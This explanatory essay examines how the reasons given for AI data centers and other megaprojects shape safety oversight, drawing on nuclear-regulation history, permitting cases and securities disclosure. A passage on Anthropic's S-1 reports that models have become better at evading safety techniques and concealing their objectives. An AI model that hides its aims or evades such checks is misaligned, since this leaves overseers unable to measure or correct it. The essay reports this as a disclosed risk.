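# How the Justification for a Megaproject Shapes Its Safety Oversight

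## The AI building boom and the bodies that check large projects

An AI data center is a group of buildings that house specialised computer chips, on which companies develop and run artificial intelligence systems. Companies train these systems by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through the chips until the systems pick up the patterns in the data. The largest sites now need about as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces. Defenders of such a site have to give a public reason for it, and that reason may affect who checks the site for safety, what its builders can keep secret and who is held responsible if people are harmed.

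Three justifications for megaprojects recur. The commercial justification is that a project will bring profit, jobs, tax revenue or growth. The national-security justification is that the country needs the project to defend itself or to stay ahead of a rival, and a government may give that claim legal force with a formal designation such as "critical defense facility". Some supporters go further and offer a civilizational justification, that the project serves the progress or survival of humanity as a whole. One document can use more than one of these. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy report from the company that develops the Claude models, calls building AI in the United States "a national security and economic imperative".

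### Megaprojects and the size of the buildout

A megaproject is a construction or technology programme that usually costs at least $1 billion, takes years and affects very many people. This definition follows Flyvbjerg's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), which adds that megaprojects involve many public and private parties and aim to change the society around them. Locatelli's *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) notes that a $100 million project can qualify in some settings, and counts nuclear power plants as clear cases. According to Flyvbjerg, the first projects to cost billions were the Manhattan Project and, later, the Apollo programme.

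Flyvbjerg also found that nine in ten megaprojects overrun their budgets, and concluded that their cost-benefit studies and environmental assessments generally cannot be trusted. He based this conclusion on bad forecasts of cost and demand, mostly for railways, roads, tunnels and public computer systems, so it applies only loosely to private data centers. It still matters to any regulator who must rely on a developer's own forecasts.

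By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg tally reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. A similar tally in July, without Oracle, came to about $2.4 trillion. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of the October total, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. The total includes $1.3 trillion in leases that have yet to start, some of which run for 30 years. It also includes some spending unrelated to data centers, and the companies report their figures in different ways. The spending has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash on operations and investment than their businesses bring in.

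The largest AI data center that the research group Epoch AI tracks is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the capacity of its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts (MW) in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Because the New Carlisle figure is the most the hardware can draw, the comparison may overstate the site's actual use. The figure also leaves out cooling and other equipment, for which Epoch AI usually adds about a fifth at Amazon's sites, so New Carlisle would need some 1,240 MW at full load. Epoch AI bases its estimates for the site on satellite images, permits and company statements. It expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which gives a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle's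 hardware.

According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, workers began clearing land at New Carlisle in February 2024, and seven buildings were running by June 2025. The estimated cost so far is $39.3 billion, and an extension due in 2028 would bring it to $72.9 billion, so New Carlisle alone is a megaproject. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be even larger by then, at about 2,263 MW. OpenAI's Stargate programme has seven US sites with a combined planned capacity of more than 9,000 MW, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* compares to the peak demand of New York City. Epoch AI calculated that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

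### Site safety and system safety

People who ask whether a data center is safe may mean either of two things. One is site safety, the protection of workers, neighbours and the environment from the buildings, power plants and waste. The New Carlisle site, for example, has backup diesel generators, whose exhaust can harm the lungs of people who live nearby. The site's air permit documents list the generators, so a regulator can see how many there are and ask for limits on their use.

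System safety means protecting people from what the AI systems trained or run at a site may do. If a model running at New Carlisle helped a criminal break into a hospital's computer network, the patients might live a thousand miles from Indiana, and the site's neighbours would notice nothing. No air permit covers that kind of harm. A data center with clean air and quiet fans could still cause it, while a harmless model can run on power from a dirty gas turbine.

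### Who ordinarily checks a large private project

Oversight means checking by a body that can obtain information and demand changes, whether or not it can stop the project. In the United States, many bodies oversee a large private project, and most review only one part of it. A report by Anthropic divides an AI site into three kinds of construction: the data center, the power plants and the transmission lines. Each may need land-use and environmental permits from local, state and federal authorities. Nearly all of these approvals must come before construction begins, though the main exception is approval to connect to the grid. Anthropic wrote the report to argue for faster approvals, so it is an interested party when it complains about delay, but its list of approvals is a fair guide to the ordinary law.

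| Body | What it can demand | Can it stop the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Local zoning or county board | Site plans, hearings, limits on noise, height and land use | Yes, mainly by refusing permission before work starts |
| State environmental regulator | Emissions data, pollution controls, monitoring | Yes, by refusing a permit or enforcing its terms |
| State utility commission | Evidence on the need for power lines and their cost | It can block the lines, though not the building |
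| Federal agencies | Permits and inspections under particular federal laws | Only where one of those laws applies |
| Courts | Documents and testimony, once somebody sues | Yes, by ordering a halt or voiding an approval |
| Legislatures | Testimony, reports, new legal duties | Yes, by passing a law |
| Insurers | Inspections and fire protection, as terms of cover | No, but lenders may refuse to finance an uninsured site |
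| Press | Public records, on the same terms as any citizen | No |

Local boards have the clearest power to block a project, because a developer who wants to build on farmland usually needs the county to rezone it. In July 2026 the supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia, unanimously rejected a change to the county plan that would have opened the way for a nearly 2,000-acre data center project (WTOP News, *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*, 2026). Such a refusal may not be final. Two companies have sued neighbouring Loudoun County for turning down a data center and a substation (Key, *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications*, 2026).

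Courts can also undo an approval, as they did in Prince William County, Virginia. In December 2023 the county's supervisors rezoned land for the Digital Gateway, a 2,100-acre data center complex beside the Manassas National Battlefield Park. Supporters thought it could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in tax revenue, while opponents objected to new power lines, construction traffic and large buildings beside the battlefield (All Virginia News, 2026, *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future*). Twelve residents sued. A county judge voided the approvals in August 2025, and the state's Court of Appeals upheld that ruling on March 31, 2026 (Andrews, 2026, *Virginia Appeals Court upholds block on Prince William Digital Gateway project*). The developer QTS dropped its final appeal that summer, ending the project (Soisson, 2026, *QTS drops appeal, ending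 plans for massive Prince William County data center*).

The Digital Gateway drew many objections, but the legal case centered on a public meeting notice, as Wittenberg (2026) noted in *Virginia appeals court halts data center near Civil War battlefield*. Procedure also decided a case in Botetourt County, in western Virginia, where a resident argued that local officials and Google's property developer had broken the laws on open meetings and open records. In November 2026 a judge halted construction of a Google data center there and ordered a public hearing, according to Dickens (2026) in *Judge halts Google data center construction in Botetourt County, orders public hearing*. A court can stop construction that has already begun, but only if somebody sues, and it rules on the legal violation alleged, so it may never consider whether a data center is safe to live beside.

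State regulators deal with that question more directly. The extension at New Carlisle needs an air quality permit, and the application, filed in May 2026, also helps outsiders estimate how large the site will become. State utility commissions must approve new transmission lines, which Anthropic says take more than ten years to complete on average. A new power plant typically waits four to six years for permission to connect to the grid. New Carlisle went from cleared land to running buildings in about 16 months, and developers have looked for ways around the longer waits for power. Epoch AI found that at least three of the seven Stargate sites will use their own gas plants. This avoids the wait for a grid connection, although states generally require a separate approval for on-site power.

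Federal agencies have lost some of their authority over these projects. Under the Clean Water Act, a builder who wants to fill in a protected stream or wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, but in 2023 the Supreme Court sharply reduced the number of streams and wetlands that the law protects. *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026), which draws on a POLITICO analysis of Army Corps documents and permit records, reports that at least 26 data centers are being built in sensitive streams and wetlands with streamlined permits, and dozens more have no wetlands permit at all. Near Canton, Ohio, a nurse practitioner named Krista Meredith learned of an Amazon-backed data center when construction equipment was already on the site. The project had received the only federal permit it needed the previous August, and the public had no chance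 to comment on it. In Milam County, Texas, the developers of a site linked to Stargate withdrew their permit request after concluding that federal law no longer covered its wetlands.

State and local rules, from zoning to fire safety, still apply to such sites. But when a project needs fewer federal permits, its opponents have fewer decisions to challenge in court. Where federal jurisdiction ends, enforcement falls to the states, whose wetland laws vary. Worker safety is regulated separately. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration can inspect a building site and fine an employer, but it needs a court order to halt work that puts people in imminent danger.

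Insurers and reporters have no public authority over a project. An insurer can be strict about fire, since it would pay for the damage, but it has little reason to examine harms its policy excludes. The press can obtain information but can't demand changes, so it falls just short of oversight in the strict sense. Its work still matters because the other bodies use it. The Canton and Milam County cases, for example, came to wider notice through reporters who read permit files.

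Legislatures can act on every site in a state at once. In June 2026, New York's lawmakers passed a bill to halt permits for large new data centers for one year (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the pause by executive order on July 14, for up to a year, while the state writes rules to protect its environment and power grid (Associated Press, 2026, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*). The pause covers projects that need more than 50 MW, about a twentieth of New Carlisle's present capacity. Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, counted 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict new data centers. Maine's legislators had approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

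### From the Manhattan Project to today's nuclear agencies

A legislature can also replace the overseers, as Congress has done with nuclear energy. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project in secret during the Second World War. In 1946 Congress created a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the bomb plants and laboratories at the start of 1947. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the AEC developed and produced nuclear weapons while also promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Governing Legislation*. Congress broke it up in 1974, after years of criticism that its safety rules were too weak and that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. President Gerald Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration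 took over the AEC's work on January 19, 1975. The latter became part of the new Department of Energy (DOE) on October 1, 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). Today the NRC licenses civilian reactors, while the DOE is responsible for the nuclear weapons plants.

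## What a justification is and how it can change oversight

Since Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, who oversees an American nuclear plant has depended largely on the plant's purpose. An AI data center is harder to classify by purpose because its supporters usually give several at once.

A justification is the reason supporters give publicly for a project. It names a benefit and the people who will receive it, so anyone can ask whether the benefit is real and worth the risk. It may differ from a motive, which is what drives the supporters. Flyvbjerg lists four pleasures that draw people to megaprojects: engineers enjoy pushing technology to its limits, politicians enjoy building monuments, business people and trade unions enjoy the money and jobs, and lovers of design enjoy large and beautiful structures. Most of these motives never appear in a planning application.

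A designation is a formal act, such as a president's order, that gives a project a special legal status. Governments usually cite a justification when they designate a project, but a company can talk about national security for years without receiving any legal status. A slogan is weaker than a justification because it praises a project without naming a benefit that anyone could check. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used a slogan at the White House in January 2025 when he called Stargate "the most important project of this era" (official transcript, Trump, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, 2025).

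Slogans can still matter if people build plans around them. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Chessen and Martell (2025) argued in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that the choice of historical model is "not merely about branding". The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, but the Army ran the Manhattan Project in secret, while civilians ran Apollo in public. Chessen and Martell preferred Apollo because they expected a secret AI programme to lose the public's trust.

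Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen took the opposite side in *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. They use "Manhattan Project" to propose who should guard a site. They want Army reservists to help build data centers, and teams of counterintelligence agents and cyber specialists to help protect them. Kwon directs strategic operations at Army headquarters, so the plan would enlarge the role of his own service.

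### The reasons given for Stargate

OpenAI announced Stargate on January 21, 2025, as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years. The first funders were OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and MGX, an investment firm from the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) has 16 sentences, excluding a later update. Twelve cover money, partners and building plans, and the other four give the reasons for the project.

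| Wording | Justification |
|---|---|
| "create hundreds of thousands of American jobs" | Commercial |
| "support the re-industrialization of the United States" | Commercial |
| "massive economic benefit for the entire world" | Commercial, though the beneficiaries are everybody |
| "secure American leadership in AI" | National security, or possibly commercial |
| "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies" | National security |
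| "for the benefit of all of humanity" | Civilizational |
| "elevate humanity" | Civilizational |

"Leadership" is the hardest phrase to classify, because it could equally mean winning customers or staying ahead of a hostile state. The announcement does not use the word "profit". S&P Global (2025) noted that it put political and economic benefits ahead of technical concerns, and that its focus on America was slightly at odds with its reliance on foreign funders. OpenAI did not ask for any legal status or mention a safety regulator.

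President Trump offered legal help the same day. "I'm going to help a lot through emergency declarations," he said, and he promised to make it easy for the companies to generate electricity at their own plants. He also called China a competitor. Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, said that Stargate was "not just for business" and predicted an artificial superintelligence that would solve problems nobody had thought solvable. Larry Ellison of Oracle talked about cancer vaccines. Trump heard all three justifications within a few minutes, so the transcript doesn't show which of them, if any, mattered to him.

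A justification is also a poor guide to motives. Son told Trump that the partners would not have decided to go ahead if Trump had lost the election. A few minutes earlier, Ellison had said that the first data centers were already under construction in Texas. Both statements may be true, since the $500 billion plan went far beyond Texas, but Son had an obvious reason to flatter Trump.

Stargate's stated reasons can't have caused two decisions made before its announcement. Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI the day before the announcement, as Just Security reported. Republicans had promised this in their platform because the order "hinders AI innovation", which is closer to a commercial reason than a military one. Biden had ordered the leasing of Defense and Energy Department land for giant data centers a week before leaving office.

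### How words could change safety

A justification can affect safety only if three things happen in turn. First, officials must respond to it by giving the project a special legal status or by showing political deference, which means letting the project through without the usual questions. Second, that status or deference must change who checks the site, what its builders have to disclose or who pays for harm. Third, people at the site must behave differently. They might put off a repair because no outside inspector will visit, or because the government has promised to pay any damages.

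The justification does not change oversight if officials refuse the request, or if they would have granted it whatever reason they heard. This is hard to check when officials defer, because deference leaves few documents. Glickman, Kak and Myers West argued in an op-ed that talk of an arms race makes any restraint on AI companies look unpatriotic. Kak and Myers West run AI Now, a research institute critical of the large AI companies. If the op-ed is right, some officials will never propose a rule, and a researcher who looks only at votes and permits will miss the effect.

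A new status may also leave the existing oversight in place. An emergency declaration that speeds up a federal permit may not affect a state air permit or a county zoning vote. A legislature, by contrast, can remove a legal duty altogether. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, resisted the Endangered Species Act while building the Tellico Dam. It lost before government agencies and in court, then won an exemption from Congress. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) cites the dam as a case of a public body escaping regulation through politics.

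Even a real change in oversight may not change conduct. If a company loses a great deal of money whenever its plant shuts down, it has a reason to prevent accidents whoever inspects it. Conduct can also change while the rules stay the same, if the penalties stop working. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business for breaking environmental rules. A fine on a public agency also falls on the taxpayers whom the regulator is supposed to protect.

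### Who has to accept a security claim

Political scientists have studied the start of this chain as securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They argue that a speaker who presents an issue as a threat to survival, real or imaginary, is trying to take it out of normal politics so that officials may use measures people would otherwise reject. The theory covers how people come to treat an issue as a security matter, not whether they are right to do so.

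*'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the research, lists the main parts of the process: a speaker who claims there is a threat, the source of the threat, what it endangers, and an audience that has to agree. In the case of Stargate, company executives and the president claimed that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States. Their audience included Congress, federal agencies and the public.

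Buzan and his co-authors held that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such", so a speech alone is not enough. A proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI tested this in Congress in 2025. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban on May 22, 2025, but it never became law. The security argument failed, though perhaps only in part, because a legislator can worry about China and still want states to keep their own laws.

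Speakers often face several audiences and may not need to persuade them all. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to win over the public but secured a vote in Parliament, which was enough. The review therefore separates moral support from a formal mandate. A data center could likewise receive special status from Washington while most of its neighbours oppose it.

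The theory is weaker on how to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim. One suggestion in the literature is to look for a change in policy, but if that change is the only evidence of acceptance, acceptance can't also explain it. To test the first step of the chain, a researcher would need separate evidence, such as officials' private records of why they granted a status, or a similar project whose backers asked for the same treatment but gave a different reason.

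AI may be an easy subject for this kind of claim. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that abstract threats meet little resistance when people have no direct experience that contradicts them. Nobody has experienced defeat by a rival's superintelligence, but people near a data center know how loud its generators are. The paper also notes that security agencies can classify information and decide who may take part in a programme. Once they do, outsiders find it harder to check whether the original claim was true.

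### How promoters sell a project

Securitization theory does little to explain why a speaker picks one reason over another. Flyvbjerg's research on transport projects suggests that promoters shape their case to win approval. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) compared forecasts with results for 258 projects in 20 countries. Costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Cost estimates did not improve over the 70 years of data. A companion study of 208 projects found that rail lines carried 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast.

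Flyvbjerg considered three explanations for this. If the cause were honest error, he reasoned, forecasts would miss in both directions and improve with experience. Optimism fits the data better, but he doubted that a whole profession could stay naive for seventy years. That left strategic misrepresentation, which his later *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) defines as distorting information deliberately and systematically for strategic purposes. He expects it to be strongest where political pressure is high, as on large strategic projects.

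Flyvbjerg's direct evidence of intent comes from interviews with British officials, planners and consultants. One planner said that planners often know a budget is too low but find it difficult to tell politicians, who know that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Another interviewee described approval as "passing the test". An American study of public transport by Wachs reached similar conclusions. Flyvbjerg sums up the method as a formula: underestimated costs plus overestimated benefits equals funding. As a result, the projects with the most attractive estimates tend to turn out worst.

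The statistics alone do not prove anybody lied. Suppose honest engineers estimate the cost of ten similar tunnels, some too high and some too low, and a government builds the three that look cheapest. Those three will probably run over budget, because their estimates are the most likely to be too low. Road traffic is also an exception to the pattern, averaging 9.5% above forecast. The case for deliberate distortion therefore depends heavily on the interviews.

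More recent figures for a broader collection of projects are less bleak on cost alone. Dan Gardner, Flyvbjerg's co-author, says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that just under half finished on budget. Only 8.5% were both on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the benefits their promoters had promised.

None of this research measured accidents or pollution, but it shows that promoters choose a justification to suit a particular approver. A promoter is likely to talk to a county board about tax revenue and to a president about China. If projects with a national-security justification receive lighter oversight, it is therefore hard to tell why. The justification may have persuaded officials to relax the rules, or companies may talk about security mainly where officials are already willing to relax them.

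An overseer can partly correct for a promoter's optimism by looking at how similar projects turned out, a method called reference class forecasting. In 2004, planners estimated that a proposed Edinburgh tram line would cost £320 million. Adjusting for the record of earlier projects raised the estimate to £400 million, which still left a 20% risk of an overrun. The method needs many comparable projects, and an AI site larger than any yet built has few.

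### Separating the label from the hazard

The main objection to the argument is that dangerous projects tend to be justified on national-security grounds. A factory that makes plutonium for bombs would be hazardous no matter who oversaw it. If such plants have worse safety records than ordinary factories, the cause may be the plutonium, along with wartime haste and old equipment. A simple comparison between security projects and commercial ones can't separate these causes from the effect of the justification.

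Comparing the same kind of machine under two overseers can reduce the problem. The DOE and the NRC, for instance, have both overseen nuclear reactors. If the hazard alone explains safety records, similar machines should have similar records regardless of who oversees them.

Konisky and Teodoro made a related comparison on a much larger scale, between public and private owners subject to the same laws. They used records from more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break Clean Air Act rules, and 20% less likely to be fined when they did. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations under the Safe Drinking Water Act.

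The researchers explain their finding by arguing that public managers need political support to raise money for improvements and that regulators find public bodies harder to punish. However, public bodies may also take on work that private firms avoid. A public hospital with poorer patients may simply have less money for a new boiler. The study also looked at ordinary local services with no security label, so it supports only the later part of the chain, from weaker enforcement to worse conduct.

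Another approach is to follow one project before and after its label changes. The site and machinery stay the same, but other things may change at the same time, so economists add a comparison group. Suppose emergency shutdowns fall from four a year to two at relabelled plants, and from four to three at similar plants that kept their old label. The estimated effect of relabelling is then one fewer shutdown a year, the difference between the two falls.

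Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used this method on American reactors. After states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. Hausman found that safety improved, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. Her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), argues that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents.

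That result weakened when *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* re-examined the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns and corrected several problems. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. So the sales probably did no great harm to safety, but the evidence that they helped is weak. Because the sales changed the owners and their incentives while the NRC remained the regulator, they test the effect of commercial pressure, not of a change in regulator.

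The remaining comparison looks at the same label used by different institutions. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) examined official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They measured which words appeared near "safety" more often than chance would predict. The most strongly associated word was "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American texts and "stability" in the Chinese texts, where a single word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. The central procedures also differed, with the EU texts focusing on certifying products before sale and the Chinese texts on labelling AI-generated content.

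Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things, so a label may not have the same effect everywhere. But they counted words, which can't show how often anyone inspects a site or gets hurt there. A stronger test would compare accident records at organisations, such as the US Navy's reactor programme and the nuclear weapons plants, that share a national-security justification but have run their safety checks differently.

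## The commercial justification

Most data centers have no special legal status, and people who defend them on commercial grounds would say they need none. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The owner loses money if the site burns, breaks down or closes, so it will take care.
2. Where harm would fall on other people, regulators and courts will prevent it or make the owner pay.
3. A commercial project therefore needs no oversight beyond what the law requires of any business.

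Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't require owners to be good people. But it holds only if the owner's losses would be roughly as large as the harm the owner could cause, and if regulators are willing to refuse a project they might like to see built. Civilian nuclear power has tested both conditions for seventy years.

### What the owner stands to lose

Owners have the most reason to prevent accidents that would also stop the business. A fire in a data center would destroy very expensive chips, so Amazon has a strong reason to prevent one even without an inspector. Owners have less commercial reason to prevent harms that don't interrupt the computing, such as neighbours breathing exhaust from the backup generators or a model helping a criminal.

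An owner who bears only part of the loss from an accident will tend to spend too little on safety. Suppose a fault has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that would cost the owner $2 billion and everybody else $20 billion. The expected loss is $2 million a year for the owner and $22 million for society. A repair costing $5 million a year is well worth making for society, but the owner saves money by leaving the fault alone. A court could correct this by making the owner pay the other $20 billion, if the owner can afford it.

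Idle time is also expensive. If the estimated $39.3 billion spent at New Carlisle lost its value evenly over five years, a crude assumption, each idle month would waste about $650 million. Amazon therefore has a strong reason to prevent breakdowns, but also to avoid waiting for permits or stopping for repairs it could postpone.

FirstEnergy, which operated the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, postponed a shutdown of this kind in 2001. The NRC wanted reactors like Davis-Besse's inspected by the end of the year for cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. FirstEnergy preferred to wait for its next refuelling, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten about six inches into the steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. No accident followed, but the plant stayed shut for two years,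 and repairs and replacement power cost the company roughly $600 million.

FirstEnergy had a strong financial reason to find that hole early. But its managers also knew what a shutdown would cost, and they had played down signs of corrosion for years. Hausman's research on reactor sales suggests that, on average, profit-seeking owners are no worse on safety than regulated utilities, but an average is weak evidence about the rare plant whose managers misjudge a danger.

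### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The second premise depends on who the regulator is. The AEC both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power, and it invited private companies to build demonstration reactors. A group led by the utility Detroit Edison proposed one on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit, and named it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It was a fast breeder, a reactor meant to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water.

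The AEC asked its advisory committee of reactor experts to review the plan. In June 1956 the committee replied that nobody yet had enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. A small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted the previous November, and the experts wanted more tests. The AEC withheld their report from the public. In August it let construction begin, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before it operated the plant. People outside the AEC learned of the warning because one of its commissioners, Thomas Murray, had told Congress.

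Labour unions led by the United Auto Workers sued. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two for the AEC, holding that the agency could wait to make its final safety finding until the company had built the plant. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, warning that once a company has invested millions, the momentum favours the applicant over the public.

On October 5, 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted. The operators shut the reactor down. The accident injured nobody and released no dangerous amount of radiation outside the plant. The company restarted the reactor in 1970 and closed it for good in 1972.

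The accident only partly vindicated the advisers. They had doubted that anyone understood breeders well enough, but they had not predicted this blockage. The piece of metal came from a plate that the designers had added late as a precaution. The AEC's conduct in 1956 is better evidence against the second premise, because the regulator had a relevant warning and hid it. Its officials wanted private reactors to succeed, and publishing the warning would have embarrassed them. But the agency had also inherited the secrecy of the wartime bomb programme, so its promotional role may not fully explain why it hid the warning.

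Congress responded in 1957 by making the advisory committee permanent and requiring the AEC to publish the committee's reports on reactor applications and hold public hearings. The same law limited what reactor owners would have to pay after an accident, which seems inconsistent with the idea that owners bear their own losses.

### What the 1974 split fixed

The 1957 law made advice public but left the AEC to both promote and regulate nuclear power. The 1974 Energy Reorganization Act broke up the agency and gave licensing to the NRC, whose commissioners had no reactor programme of their own to defend. An expert's concern about a commercial reactor now went to officials whose success did not depend on the project's survival.

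The split did less to change attitudes, partly because the NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff and rules. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. More than twenty years later, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the Davis-Besse delay largely to spare the company money.

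Three Mile Island also produced some of the best evidence for the first premise. Nuclear companies realised that one careless operator could turn the public against all of them, so in 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The companies had a financial reason to take this self-regulation seriously, but they set it up only after an accident, and the NRC could still shut down a plant that ignored the institute's advice.

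Congress has since moved the NRC slightly back towards promotion. The 2024 ADVANCE Act required it to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The 1974 split also left the government's nuclear weapons plants under an agency that both ran them and judged their safety.

### What a company must tell investors

Commercial status adds one overseer that a secret government programme doesn't have. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that offers shares to the American public must first publish a registration statement on its business, finances and main risks, and investors can sue if the statement is misleading. Anthropic filed its statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26, 2026.

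Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that risks take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It disclosed that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could undermine that work. Anthropic added that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

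A zoning board would not think to ask about any of this. In one of the warnings, which also bears directly on the commercial argument, Anthropic said that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, could cover. If that is right, the people harmed could not count on full compensation, and the prospect of paying damages would not make a company careful enough.

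The SEC doesn't vouch for these statements. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff can ask for fuller disclosure and hold up the sale of shares, but they can't order Anthropic to retrain a model.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the filing's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But length is a poor measure of candour, because a company is harder to sue over a risk it has warned investors about. Nolan thought these were perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever to appear in such a filing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played the danger down. He complained that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, and noted that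 Anthropic would slow development only if the whole industry did. Both readings are plausible. The warnings are blunt for a share offering but mild beside the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

Securities law also requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, who may not care about the same things as neighbours. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argued that AI needs a second prospectus because the first has little about the risks to everybody else. For example, a listed company must report a government pollution case if it expects penalties above a threshold, which it can set between $300,000 and $1 million. Smoke that bothers a few hundred households may never lead to such a case. At New Carlisle, Amazon owns the chips and would probably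 have to pay any fine over the generators, so the fine might never appear in Anthropic's filings.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has duties somewhat beyond ordinary commercial ones. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity. But under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance. Outside investors who find the risks alarming can sell their shares, but they probably can't change the company's policy. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

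### Air permits, acid rain and public notice in 2026

While Anthropic was preparing these disclosures for investors, federal regulators were moving to loosen requirements for data centers. The Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large new source of pollution, such as a gas power plant. "Major" sources, which could emit more than a set amount each year, face stricter review than "minor" ones. State and local agencies issue most permits, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets minimum rules.

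In May the EPA (2026) proposed letting developers build parts that emit nothing, such as cement pads, wiring and piping, before they have a major-source permit. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process*, noted that this would include certain building shells and warned developers that they could still be refused a permit after starting work. Starting early is a financial risk for the developer, but it also raises Justice Douglas's worry about momentum, because a state official may find it hard to refuse a permit for turbines when the buildings they will power are already standing. The plan was still a proposal on October 1, when the EPA last updated its *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*.

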